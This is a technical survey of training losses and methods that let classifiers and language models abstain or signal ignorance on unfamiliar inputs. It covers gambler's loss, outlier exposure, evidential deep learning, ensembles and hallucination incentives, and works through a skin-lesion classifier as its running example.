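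The evidence that the gambler's loss helps with unfamiliar inputs is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to separate two overlapping clouds of points centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then tested it with a third cloud at (5, −5). The network rejected the new cloud about as readily as points on the border between the classes, while a network that abstained based on the entropy of its predictions rejected it much later. But the new cloud lies on an extension of the border, where the two original classes would be equally likely. A cloud at (5, 5), deep on one side, would have been a harder test.

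DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, instead let the network buy hints during training. The network outputs class probabilities and a separate confidence c. Training mixes the right answer into the prediction, more heavily when c is low, and charges for the help. If p is the probability that the network gave the right class, the loss is

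−ln(c × p + 1 − c) − λ ln c,

where λ sets the price of a hint. The network gains most from lowering c on images that it would otherwise get wrong.

For CIFAR-10, the constant solution has confidence c = λ/(0.9 + 0.9λ). When λ is below 0.9, the constant solution for the lesion classifier has c = λ/(λ + 0.05) and gives "benign" a probability of 100%. At λ = 0.1, the confidence is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 67% for the lesion classifier. DeVries and Taylor tuned their system so that the best cut-off was around 50%. With that cut-off, the lesion classifier would answer "benign" by default.

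| Loss and decision rule | Default with ten equally common classes | Default with 95% benign |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, always name the likeliest class | Answers at 10% confidence | Answers "benign" |
| Log loss, answer above 80% confidence | Abstains | Answers "benign" |
| Squared error on payoffs of +1, −4 and 0 | Abstains | Answers "benign" |
| Gambler's loss, o = 1.5 | Reserves 100% | Bets 85% on "benign" |
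| Hint-buying loss, λ = 0.1 | Confidence 10% | Confidence 67% |

The hint calculation is a rough guide, because DeVries and Taylor had to modify the method. With a fixed λ, c often rose to 1 on every image, so they adjusted λ during training to keep the average penalty for hints near a set target. A developer should therefore compute the default with the final λ. They also gave hints on only half of the images, because networks otherwise relied on the hints instead of learning difficult distinctions. At λ = 0.1, this raises the constant confidence on CIFAR-10 from 10% to 19%. Finally, they heavily altered the training images so that the network would keep making some mistakes, which it needs to learn when to lower c.

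The method worked fairly well on real images, though training included no unfamiliar ones. In one CIFAR-10 network, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 41.6% to 19.2%, while classification error rose slightly, from 5.28% to 5.44%. DeVries and Taylor also showed that a developer with no unfamiliar examples can set the cut-off using familiar images that the network misclassifies, though detection is then somewhat worse.

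A confidence score that catches mistakes on familiar images may not be the best for spotting unfamiliar ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many confidence scores on networks trained with the gambler's loss, the hint-buying loss and ordinary log loss. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at catching mistakes. For spotting unfamiliar images with convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes led when the shift from the training data was small. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew.

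### Changing a language model's default

A designer can avoid the imbalance problem when fine-tuning a pretrained language model, because the default output comes mainly from the fine-tuning questions that the model found hard. In the multiple-choice experiment, for example, the model's answers drifted towards B and C. The designer can therefore predict the default by computing the best blind guess for the hard questions alone, and can relabel those questions to change it.

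In their work on unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, Kang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three versions:

- The version trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
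- The version trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions gave that response increasingly often as familiarity fell, and still answered most familiar questions correctly.
- The version trained with the same share of "I don't know" labels, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions, abstained at about the same rate whatever the familiarity.

The third version shows that where the labels are placed matters, as well as how many there are. Relabeling may also remove a source of false answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that as models eventually learn fine-tuning examples with new knowledge, their tendency to hallucinate rises linearly.

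The same approach works with rewards. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for abstaining. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models trained with −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed, and those trained with 0 increasingly abstained. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models to abstain on 40% or 50% of questions. This step matters because reinforcement learning can't reward a response that the model never produces.

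Reward models, which score another model's answers during training, also have default outputs. Kang and colleagues trained several to judge whether an answer was correct. For every model, half of the familiar training examples were correct. The models drifted towards approving unfamiliar answers when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards rejecting them when all were incorrect.

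To get the cautious default in longer texts, the researchers trained a reward model on Llama 2 7B's own biographies and plot summaries. They trained the standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which could include correct facts that Llama could not verify. An automated fact-checker scored both sets of texts, giving +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Llama's texts on unfamiliar subjects contain many errors, so most of them scored low. The table shows the average share of true facts in the final models' texts.

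| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained by reinforcement learning produced similar numbers of true facts, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. The fact-checker marked just "short films" as wrong.

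The cautious default may not explain the whole improvement. The cautious reward model also learned from texts much more like those it later scored, which could have made it more accurate in general. The same fact-checker supplied the training scores and graded the final texts, so the models may partly have learned its biases.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a single task, and they say their account does not describe partly familiar questions well. A developer applying the method to a newer model would need to measure again which questions are unfamiliar to it, because labels made for Llama 2 would train a more knowledgeable model to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

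## Training on examples that stand in for the unfamiliar

Relabeling hard questions with "I don't know" works for a language model because its developer can find questions it gets wrong. The developers of the lesion classifier have no photographs of the unknown condition, but they can collect photographs of other things and train the classifier to be unsure about those, hoping it will also be unsure about unfamiliar photographs they didn't collect.

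### The loss and its best output

The best-known method of this kind is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It trains a classifier on real data and on a second dataset of stand-ins for the unfamiliar. The loss is

average log loss on the real data + λ × average log loss on the stand-ins,

where the correct answer for every stand-in is an equal probability for each of the K classes. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, and 0.5 is a common choice for images.

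Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, point out that giving each stand-in a random label would have the same effect on average, only with more noise. Outlier exposure is therefore ordinary log loss on an enlarged population, and its best output at any input is the share of each class there. Let r be how common inputs like this one are in the real data (their density), s how common they are among the stand-ins, and p the true probability of a class when the input is real. The best output for that class is

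(r × p + λ × s × 1/K) / (r + λ × s).

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The output is an average of the true probability and 1/K, weighted by r and λs. The table lists the output for ten classes, a true probability of 0.99 and λ = 0.5.

| Density of real data compared with stand-ins | Best confidence |
|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 0.95 |
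| Equal | 0.69 |
| Ten times lower | 0.25 |
| No real data, only stand-ins | 0.10 |
| Neither | Undefined (0/0) |

Where neither dataset has examples, the loss doesn't constrain the output, which again depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Training on uniform random noise would in theory solve this, because the noise distribution gives every possible image some density. But Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a network learns little about other photographs by learning to tell photographs from noise.

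The lesion classifier has two classes, so its target on stand-ins is 50% benign, which leads to a referral. Unlike changing the default, this helps the classifier treat an unknown condition differently from an ordinary patient's blurred photograph. If the stand-ins resemble the unknown condition and not the blurred photograph, the unknown condition should get 50% benign and the photograph should still get 95%.

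The stand-ins also change the optimal constant solution, which matters if the classifier moves towards it on inputs unlike either dataset. At λ = 0.5 the solution is (0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.5 = 80% benign, which is the answering threshold for L = 4. At λ = 1 it is 72.5%, so a classifier that outputs it would refer the patient.

### The case for equal probabilities

A forecaster with no information about which class is right can still limit its worst-case loss. Reporting 50% benign gives a log loss of 0.69 whether the lesion is benign or malignant. Reporting 95% benign gives 0.05 if the lesion is benign and 3.0 if it is malignant. With K classes, any report gives some class a probability of 1/K or less, so the worst-case loss is at least ln K, and only the uniform report achieves that minimum.

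Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give the general result in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. If a forecaster can narrow the true probabilities down to some set, then under mild conditions the report with the lowest worst-case expected log loss is the member of the set with the highest entropy. Suppose dermatologists are sure that between 5% and 30% of unknown lesions are malignant. By this rule, the forecaster should report a 30% chance of malignancy, the value in that range closest to even odds. Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses by defining a version of entropy for each. However, they do not endorse worst-case reasoning and warn that it has its own problems.

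What counts as "equal probabilities" depends on the list of classes. Suppose the lesion classifier names twelve conditions, ten of them benign. The uniform target gives each condition 8.3%, so the benign ones add up to 83%, which is above the 80% threshold, and a hospital that adds them up would send the patient home. The designer can fix this by choosing a target that suits the decision, such as 5% for each benign condition and 25% for each malignant one. The formula for the best output still holds with the new target in place of 1/K.

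*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) defines a worst-case loss for data that shift in a known way as a game between a classifier and an opponent. The classifier chooses predicted probabilities to minimize log loss on the population where it will be used, and the opponent chooses the true label probabilities to maximize that loss. The opponent's choice must agree with certain statistics of the labeled training data, such as the average of each measurement in each class.

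With two classes, the solution is a logistic regression whose log-odds are multiplied by

(density of the input in the training data) / (density of the input in the population of use).

Suppose the log-odds before this multiplication are 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence. If such inputs are half as common in the training data as in the population of use, confidence falls to 91%. If they are a tenth as common, it falls to 61%, and if they are absent from the training data, it falls to 50%. The effect is like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

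The usual correction for shifted data gives more weight to the training examples most typical of the new population. Liu and Ziebart argue that a few examples can then dominate the loss and make the classifier overconfident. They prove that their method reduces to this reweighting when the designer assumes that the reweighted statistics hold in the new population. The classifier's confidence beyond the training data then comes from a stated assumption, which the designer can question.

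The method is difficult to use because it needs both densities. Liu and Ziebart tested it on tables with 6 to 22 columns, and had to limit the ratios to reduce the effect of errors in their density estimates. The method is much harder to apply to images. Suppose a small color photograph has 3,072 pixel values that vary independently, with a standard deviation 10% larger in the new population. For a typical new photograph, the ratio is below one in a trillion, so the classifier would report 50% for almost every patient. Outlier exposure avoids estimating densities because a network trained on both datasets learns the density ratio indirectly.

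### Whether the caution reaches outliers nobody collected

The main objection to stand-ins is that developers must choose them in advance, while the dangerous inputs may be ones nobody foresaw. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this objection by training classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with OpenImages, a broad collection of photographs, as the stand-ins. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each classifier accepted when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

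| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other OpenImages photographs | 63.7 | 3.5 | 80.8 | 1.3 |
| Classrooms | 50.0 | 0 | 78.3 | 0 |
| Smooth noise | 65.8 | 0 | 71.0 | 0.1 |
| House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 75.5 | 47.4 |
| The other CIFAR collection | 60.4 | 54.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 |

The caution did spread beyond the stand-ins, since the classifiers learned to reject even smooth noise, which looks like no photograph. The classroom result is weaker evidence because OpenImages probably includes some classrooms. The last row is discouraging. The two CIFAR collections contain similar small photographs of different classes, and outlier exposure helped only slightly in one direction and did harm in the other. An unknown skin condition among known ones is much closer to this case than to smooth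 noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a new disease as an example of a close outlier that could lead to a fatal treatment decision.

Changing the loss formula makes little difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared outlier exposure, an added "unknown" class, and a separate output trained to distinguish real data from stand-ins. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, ordinary classifiers accepted 61% of unfamiliar images, while the main versions of these methods accepted 18% to 20%. A developer's time is probably better spent choosing the stand-ins.

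An added class can be especially sensitive to that choice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. It recognized bottles and cans as unknown but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, therefore treats an added class as a rough upper bound on what developers can achieve when they already have labeled outliers.

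Stand-ins can also teach a network the wrong distinction. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when stand-ins come from a different dataset than the familiar examples, the model tends to learn the differences between the datasets. If the lesion classifier's stand-ins all came from another hospital, it might learn to recognize that hospital's camera. It would then refer ordinary moles photographed with a similar camera and still be confident about an unknown condition photographed with a familiar camera.

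Taking both datasets from the same source removes this shortcut, but detection is still hard. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as the real data and 800 others as stand-ins. With detectors set to a 95% hit rate, outlier exposure had a false-positive rate of 69%. The paper's variant lowered this to 64% but was worse overall at ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

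Li and colleagues found that training on stand-ins can also reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs that still have a right answer. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with small photographs of other classes as stand-ins. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, but accuracy on altered images of the original ten classes fell by more than 10%.

The formula for the best output suggests why. Averaging with equal probabilities never changes which class ranks first if the input has some density in the real data. But if an altered image resembles the stand-ins much more than the real data, the best output is nearly uniform, and small training errors can change which class ranks first. Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on familiar images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no change (95.2% without outlier exposure and 95.1% with it).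 The two studies used different stand-ins and networks, which may explain the disagreement.

Li and colleagues conclude that a developer must decide whether the model should handle a shift or flag it. The lesion classifier should classify an ordinary mole photographed with a new camera, but refer an unknown condition. The best stand-ins are therefore probably other skin conditions photographed with the cameras already in use.

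### Collecting stand-ins where the model will work

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, respond to the objection by taking the second dataset from the place where the model will be used. A hospital could use last month's photographs, without diagnoses. The loss is the same as for outlier exposure. Choi and colleagues make two theoretical claims about the second dataset:

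1. If it contains unfamiliar examples similar to those the model will later meet, a low enough loss guarantees that a confidence cut-off separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.
2. If the first condition holds, the developer does not need to remove familiar examples from it.

The second claim is surprising because the loss then lowers confidence on familiar images, which the model should be sure about. But those images also appear in the labeled data, which raise confidence again. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the loss for a familiar image that counts equally in both terms is lowest at a confidence of (1 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.5 = 70%. An unfamiliar image appears only in the second dataset, so its loss is lowest at 10%. Any cut-off between 10% and 70% separates the two. A fixed cut-off of 80% would refer both, so the developer has to choose a new one after training.

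The guarantee assumes that every input has one correct label, that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and that the network's output changes smoothly. It also requires training to bring the average loss very close to its minimum, within about 0.00004 when the proof's unlabeled set has 5,000 images.

The table shows how often detectors wrongly flagged familiar images when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The first two rows average over four unrelated image collections. For the last two rows, the researchers split one collection's classes in half and treated one half as unfamiliar.

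| Familiar data | Comparison method | Familiar images flagged: comparison | Confidence minimization | Accuracy: comparison | Confidence minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 6.6% | 1.0% | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 59.4% | 2.6% | 75.7% | 71.2% |
| Half of CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier | 78.6% | 66.0% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Ordinary classifier | 68.8% | 67.3% | 78.3% | 71.8% |

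The comparison with outlier exposure favors confidence minimization, which was trained on unlabeled images from the same collections as the test images. The comparison mainly measures how much a developer gains by knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect. Even with that advantage, confidence minimization did little when the unfamiliar classes were similar to the familiar ones. On half of CIFAR-100, it barely improved detection, although the second dataset included examples of the unfamiliar classes, and it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

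A second version uses held-out examples that the model misclassifies, instead of outliers, and lowers the model's confidence on them. Choi and colleagues tried this on a tumor detector trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on two others. On the 90% of cases where it was most confident, the detector was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 70.4% for an ordinary classifier. Part of this gain came from better classification, since accuracy on all cases also rose from 63.1% to 78.7%. On the original hospitals, simply training further on the held-out data worked slightly better.

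Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only inputs that the second dataset represents, and that each new population needs its own fine-tuning. Very rare conditions remain a problem because they will probably be missing from the unlabeled photographs too.

### Synthetic outliers and certificates

Some methods make their own stand-ins. Hein and colleagues used noise images and, with a procedure similar to adversarial training, lowered the model's confidence on both the images and altered versions of them. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a distribution to each class's features inside the network and draws outliers from the distribution's unlikely regions. According to *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), mixture outlier exposure blends familiar images with collected outliers pixel by pixel, producing examples between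 the two. *BootOOD* (2025) builds its outliers entirely from the features of familiar images, because even carefully chosen outlier collections may not match the fine distinctions in a task.

Synthetic outliers spare the developer a search for real ones, but they come from a model of the familiar data and may miss anything that model cannot represent. Choi and colleagues report mixed results from ImageNet tests comparing VOS with a standard score that uses no outlier training. VOS mistakenly flagged fewer familiar images on two collections of scenes (43% versus 53% on one of them), but more on a collection of plants and animals and on one of textures.

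Meinke and Hein instead build the formula for the best output into the model. They fit two mixtures of bell curves, one to the real data and a broader one to the stand-ins, and use these densities to weight an average of an ordinary network's prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. Bell curves are positive everywhere, so the 0/0 case never arises. Far from the data, the broader density dominates, so confidence must approach 1/K.

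Suppose each input is a single number, and both real data and stand-ins are centered on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The network has two classes, its confidence is 99.9% on every input, and λ = 1. The combined model's confidence is then 83% at 0, 53% at 3 and 50.2% at 4.

Meinke and Hein's method can also certify a limit on confidence for every image within a given distance of a starting image. They chose noise images around which their model's confidence could not exceed 11% on ten classes, then searched the same neighborhoods for images that would fool other detectors. Every other method failed on at least one dataset, even those that gave the original noise low confidence. The certificates are much less useful for the doctor's photograph, because the combined model will largely keep the network's original confidence if the density model places the photograph near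 ordinary moles.

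## Whether a loss can make a model report its own ignorance

The lesion classifier may output "95% benign" both for an ordinary patient with a blurred photograph, where the figure is right, and for a patient with an unknown condition, where it is only a default. If the classifier also produced a measure of its ignorance, the hospital could refer only the patient with the unknown condition.

Two coins illustrate why it is hard to train a model to report its own ignorance. One is known to be fair, and the other is drawn from a bag of identical-looking coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best prediction for a single toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads, so a loss that scores single tosses cannot distinguish knowing that a coin is fair from knowing nothing about its bias.

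### A distribution over probabilities

One proposal is to have the network output a whole distribution over the possible probabilities of heads. This should be a narrow spike at 50% for the fair coin and flat for the coin from the bag. For K classes, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at the class probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1).

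The network outputs the α's, and their sum S determines how narrow the distribution is. The probability of class k has mean m = α_k/S and variance m(1 − m)/(S + 1). With two classes, α = (1, 1) gives a flat distribution with a standard deviation of 0.29, while α = (50, 50) gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, set each α to 1 plus an output that they call the evidence for that class, which cannot be negative. They define uncertainty as u = K/S. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, S is 50, so u is 20% and the leading class has a probability of 41/50, or 82%. With no evidence at all, u is 100%, which they interpret as "I do not know". Their loss for one example is

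Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1) + λ × KL,

where y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the Brier score of the mean, and the second is the variance. The last term, the regularizer, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat Dirichlet after removing the evidence for the right class, so it penalizes only misleading evidence. Its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

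The resulting network classified 99.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. When Sensoy and colleagues gave it letters instead, its class probabilities were much closer to equal than those of the methods they compared it with.

Prior networks, introduced in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), also output a Dirichlet distribution, but the designer chooses the targets directly. The target is a narrow distribution around the right class for familiar examples and a flat one for stand-ins from another dataset. The method is outlier exposure with a different target, so it also depends on the choice of stand-ins.

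The original prior-network loss handles the fair coin badly because half of its targets are spikes near 0 and half are spikes near 1. With 100 units of evidence per target, the single distribution that fits them best has a standard deviation of 0.42, so the network would report more ignorance about a fair coin than a flat distribution represents. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) swaps the two distributions in the divergence, which makes the best report for the fair coin a single peak at 50%.

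### Why single outcomes cannot reward an honest spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argued that such losses give a network no incentive to report its ignorance faithfully. They extended the argument to losses in general in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). Its core takes four steps:

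1. The training data contain outcomes, not probabilities. A photograph comes with the label "benign", never with "70% benign", and no label records how unsure a model should be.
2. The loss can therefore compare a reported distribution Q only with an outcome, which gives ℓ(Q, heads) or ℓ(Q, tails).
3. If a forecaster's belief about the chance of heads has mean m, the expected loss from reporting Q is m × ℓ(Q, heads) + (1 − m) × ℓ(Q, tails).
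4. The spread of the belief does not appear in this formula. Two forecasters with the same m have the same expected loss for every possible report, so the same reports are best for both.

For both coins, m is 50%, so no loss of this kind can make a spike the only best report for the fair coin and a flat distribution the only best report for the other. In scoring-rule terms, no such loss is strictly proper for distributions over probabilities.

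The 2023 paper also contains a stronger theorem that, under certain conditions, a loss cannot even be proper. One of these conditions seems too weak, because the Brier score of the mean satisfies it and is still proper. Under that score, an honest report is among the best reports, along with every other distribution that has the same mean. The four steps above do not rely on this theorem.

Without a regularizer, Sensoy and colleagues' loss rewards false certainty. For the coin from the bag, with the Brier score on heads alone, a flat report incurs a loss of 0.25 for the error of the mean plus 0.083 for the variance, while a spike at 50% incurs only 0.25. Bengs and colleagues show that a spike minimizes the loss after ten tosses as well as after ten million, and that the same holds for log loss. If the loss scores only the mean, the spread has no effect on it, so training leaves the spread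 arbitrary.

### How the regularizer sets the spread

The regularizer prevents the collapse to a spike, but it also determines the answer. Several methods add a penalty of λ times the divergence from a flat Dirichlet to the average log loss under the reported distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the exact optimum for these methods. If η_k is the true probability of class k for an input, the best report has

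α_k = 1 + η_k/λ.

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. The table gives the best report for a fair coin.

| λ | Best α for heads and tails | Standard deviation | Tosses that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6, 6 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 51, 51 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 501, 501 | 0.016 | 1,000 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Someone who starts from a flat distribution and sees n tosses should add the number of heads to one α and the number of tails to the other. Setting λ = 0.01 therefore gives the network's output the same certainty as that of an observer who has seen 100 tosses, whether the network trained on 50 tosses or 50 million.

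The amount of data does not affect the reported spread because the loss applies the regularizer to every example, so the total penalty grows with the dataset. Applying it once to the whole dataset would avoid this for a single coin. The simulations by Bengs and colleagues in 2022 appear to do this, since their reported spread shrinks as tosses accumulate and depends only on the number of tosses divided by λ. But photographs of different lesions are not repeated tosses of one coin, and a single penalty does not specify how many of the photographs should count as evidence about a new one. Bengs and colleagues note that a designer could lower λ as the data grow, but the designer would still be controlling the uncertainty from outside the model.

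Sensoy and colleagues' loss has no such simple formula, because its regularizer doesn't penalize evidence for the right class, but it can be solved numerically for a coin. If the coin always lands heads, the best evidence for heads grows without limit and u approaches 0. If the coin is fair and λ = 1, the best α's are about 1.12 each. This makes u 89% however many tosses the network has seen, so an output meant to measure ignorance mostly measures chance.

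Experiments agree with the theory. Shen and colleagues trained models with several of these methods on datasets of different sizes. With more data, accuracy on test images rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Changing λ also altered the reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the spread reported by evidential networks with a direct measurement of how much predictions depend on the training set. They simulated outcomes whose true probability varied smoothly between 50% and 90%, drew 100 fresh training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and measured the variation among the 100 predictions. The reported spread differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no training data,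 and no value of λ between 0 and 0.5 brought the two close together.

That benchmark is one possible definition of epistemic uncertainty, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the ground truth. They say the regularizer sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. When they left out the regularizer and scored only the mean, repeated training on the same 1,000 examples gave very different spreads.

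### Why the scores can still rank inputs

The case for using these methods anyway rests on their results in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection only requires ranking inputs, so u can be useful even if its value means nothing. Shen and colleagues also accept this use, and show that the losses closely resemble an existing detection method, which trains a network to produce large total scores on familiar inputs and small ones on outliers. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a smaller λ always improved detection, although it also made the network's evidence values far larger.

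The optimal constant solution suggests when the ranking will work. Under Sensoy and colleagues' loss, the constant solution for ten equally common digits has a u of about 99%. Clear digits have a u near 0, so an input whose output drifts towards the constant will stand out. If 95% of lesions are benign, the constant solution has an α of about 9 for "benign" and 1 for "malignant", so its u is only 20%. A familiar kind of lesion that is benign half the time gets a u of 89%. If the output for the doctor's photograph of an unknown condition drifts to the constant, the classifier will rank the photograph as much less uncertain than that familiar lesion.

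Shen and colleagues also found that two proofs in the 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues wrongly treat the entropy of a spike as zero instead of minus infinity. One theorem, about small values of λ, fails as a result. The losses are still flawed after the correction, because the exact formula shows that the spread does not shrink to zero at any positive λ, even with unlimited data.

### Scoring pairs of outcomes

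The argument against these losses assumes that each score uses one outcome. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption by training models to predict two independent outcomes for the same input. The probability of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair coin, but 1/3 for a coin from the bag, which is the average of θ² over all biases θ from 0 to 1.

| Coin | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
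|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Drawn from the bag | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Ordinary log loss on the pair now rewards different reports for the two coins. For the coin from the bag, the honest report has an expected loss of 1.330, and treating the coin as fair raises it to 1.386.

The title of the paper refers to a student who copies an answer. Seeing the first toss does not help to predict the second if the coin is known to be fair. For a coin from the bag, a first toss of heads raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into a measure of ignorance:

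variance = P(y) × [P(y again, given y) − P(y)].

For the fair coin this is 0. For the coin from the bag it is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of a flat distribution. They proved that a model calibrated on pairs also gives the correct variance of the true probabilities, averaged over the inputs it cannot tell apart. However, pair probabilities do not determine the full shape of the distribution. A bag with equal numbers of coins biased at 21% and 79% would give almost the same pair probabilities as the original bag.

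The method needs at least some inputs with two independent outcomes. Johnson and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10H, which records how different people label the same images, and found its variance estimates better calibrated than those of existing methods. For lesions, a hospital could ask two dermatologists to read each photograph separately. If the second could see the first's diagnosis, the method would count the resulting agreement as ignorance on the model's part. Even with separate readings, it would measure the model's ignorance about what dermatologists say, which may differ from its ignorance about the disease. A second biopsy of the same lesion would add little, since it should nearly always repeat the first result.

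The guarantee also doesn't cover the doctor's photograph, because it assumes calibration on pairs. For a condition with no pairs, the reported variance depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble measures ignorance separately from the loss. The developer trains several copies of a network with an ordinary proper loss, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and then measures how much their predictions differ. No term in the loss rewards these differences. If five copies all give a 50% probability of benign, the method treats the uncertainty as chance. If they give 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the data do not determine the answer.

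Ensembles and training on pairs detect different kinds of ignorance. After a million single tosses of coins from the bag, every copy in an ensemble will predict about 50%, so the ensemble will indicate almost no ignorance about the next coin, while a model trained on pairs will output a variance of 1/12. For an input unlike any in the training set, the copies may give different predictions even though nobody has collected a pair for it. Johnson and colleagues show a related failure of ensembles in a simulation where the true probability changes too quickly for the networks to follow. Even with a large training set, the members gave nearly the same wrong probabilities.

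An ensemble also provides the probabilities missing from the first step of Bengs and colleagues' argument. A developer can train one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the predictions of all the copies in the ensemble. Shen and colleagues did this with copies trained on different random subsets of the data. The resulting network was among the best in their tests at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers, particularly on CIFAR-100, and its reported epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. The main drawback is that the developer must first train all the copies.

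Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on the copies agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. Networks that share an architecture, a loss and most of their data may also default to the same prediction on unfamiliar inputs. If every copy predicts 95% benign for the doctor's photograph, the ensemble will report almost no ignorance.

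## How accuracy-only scoring pays language models to guess

A language model can report ignorance by writing "I don't know", which is simpler than producing a distribution over probabilities. It often invents an answer instead, which people call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

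The four researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that pretraining produces a model that must sometimes invent facts, and that the tests developers use to compare models then do nothing to discourage this. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment on four leading models.

### Why pretraining produces invented facts

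Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. Suppose this text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is the share of such statements, here 20%.

Alan Turing used the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. In the example, the singleton rate therefore implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about people who don't appear in the training data. A model that imitates the text will state dates for these people as often as the text does, and those dates will nearly always be wrong.

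Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

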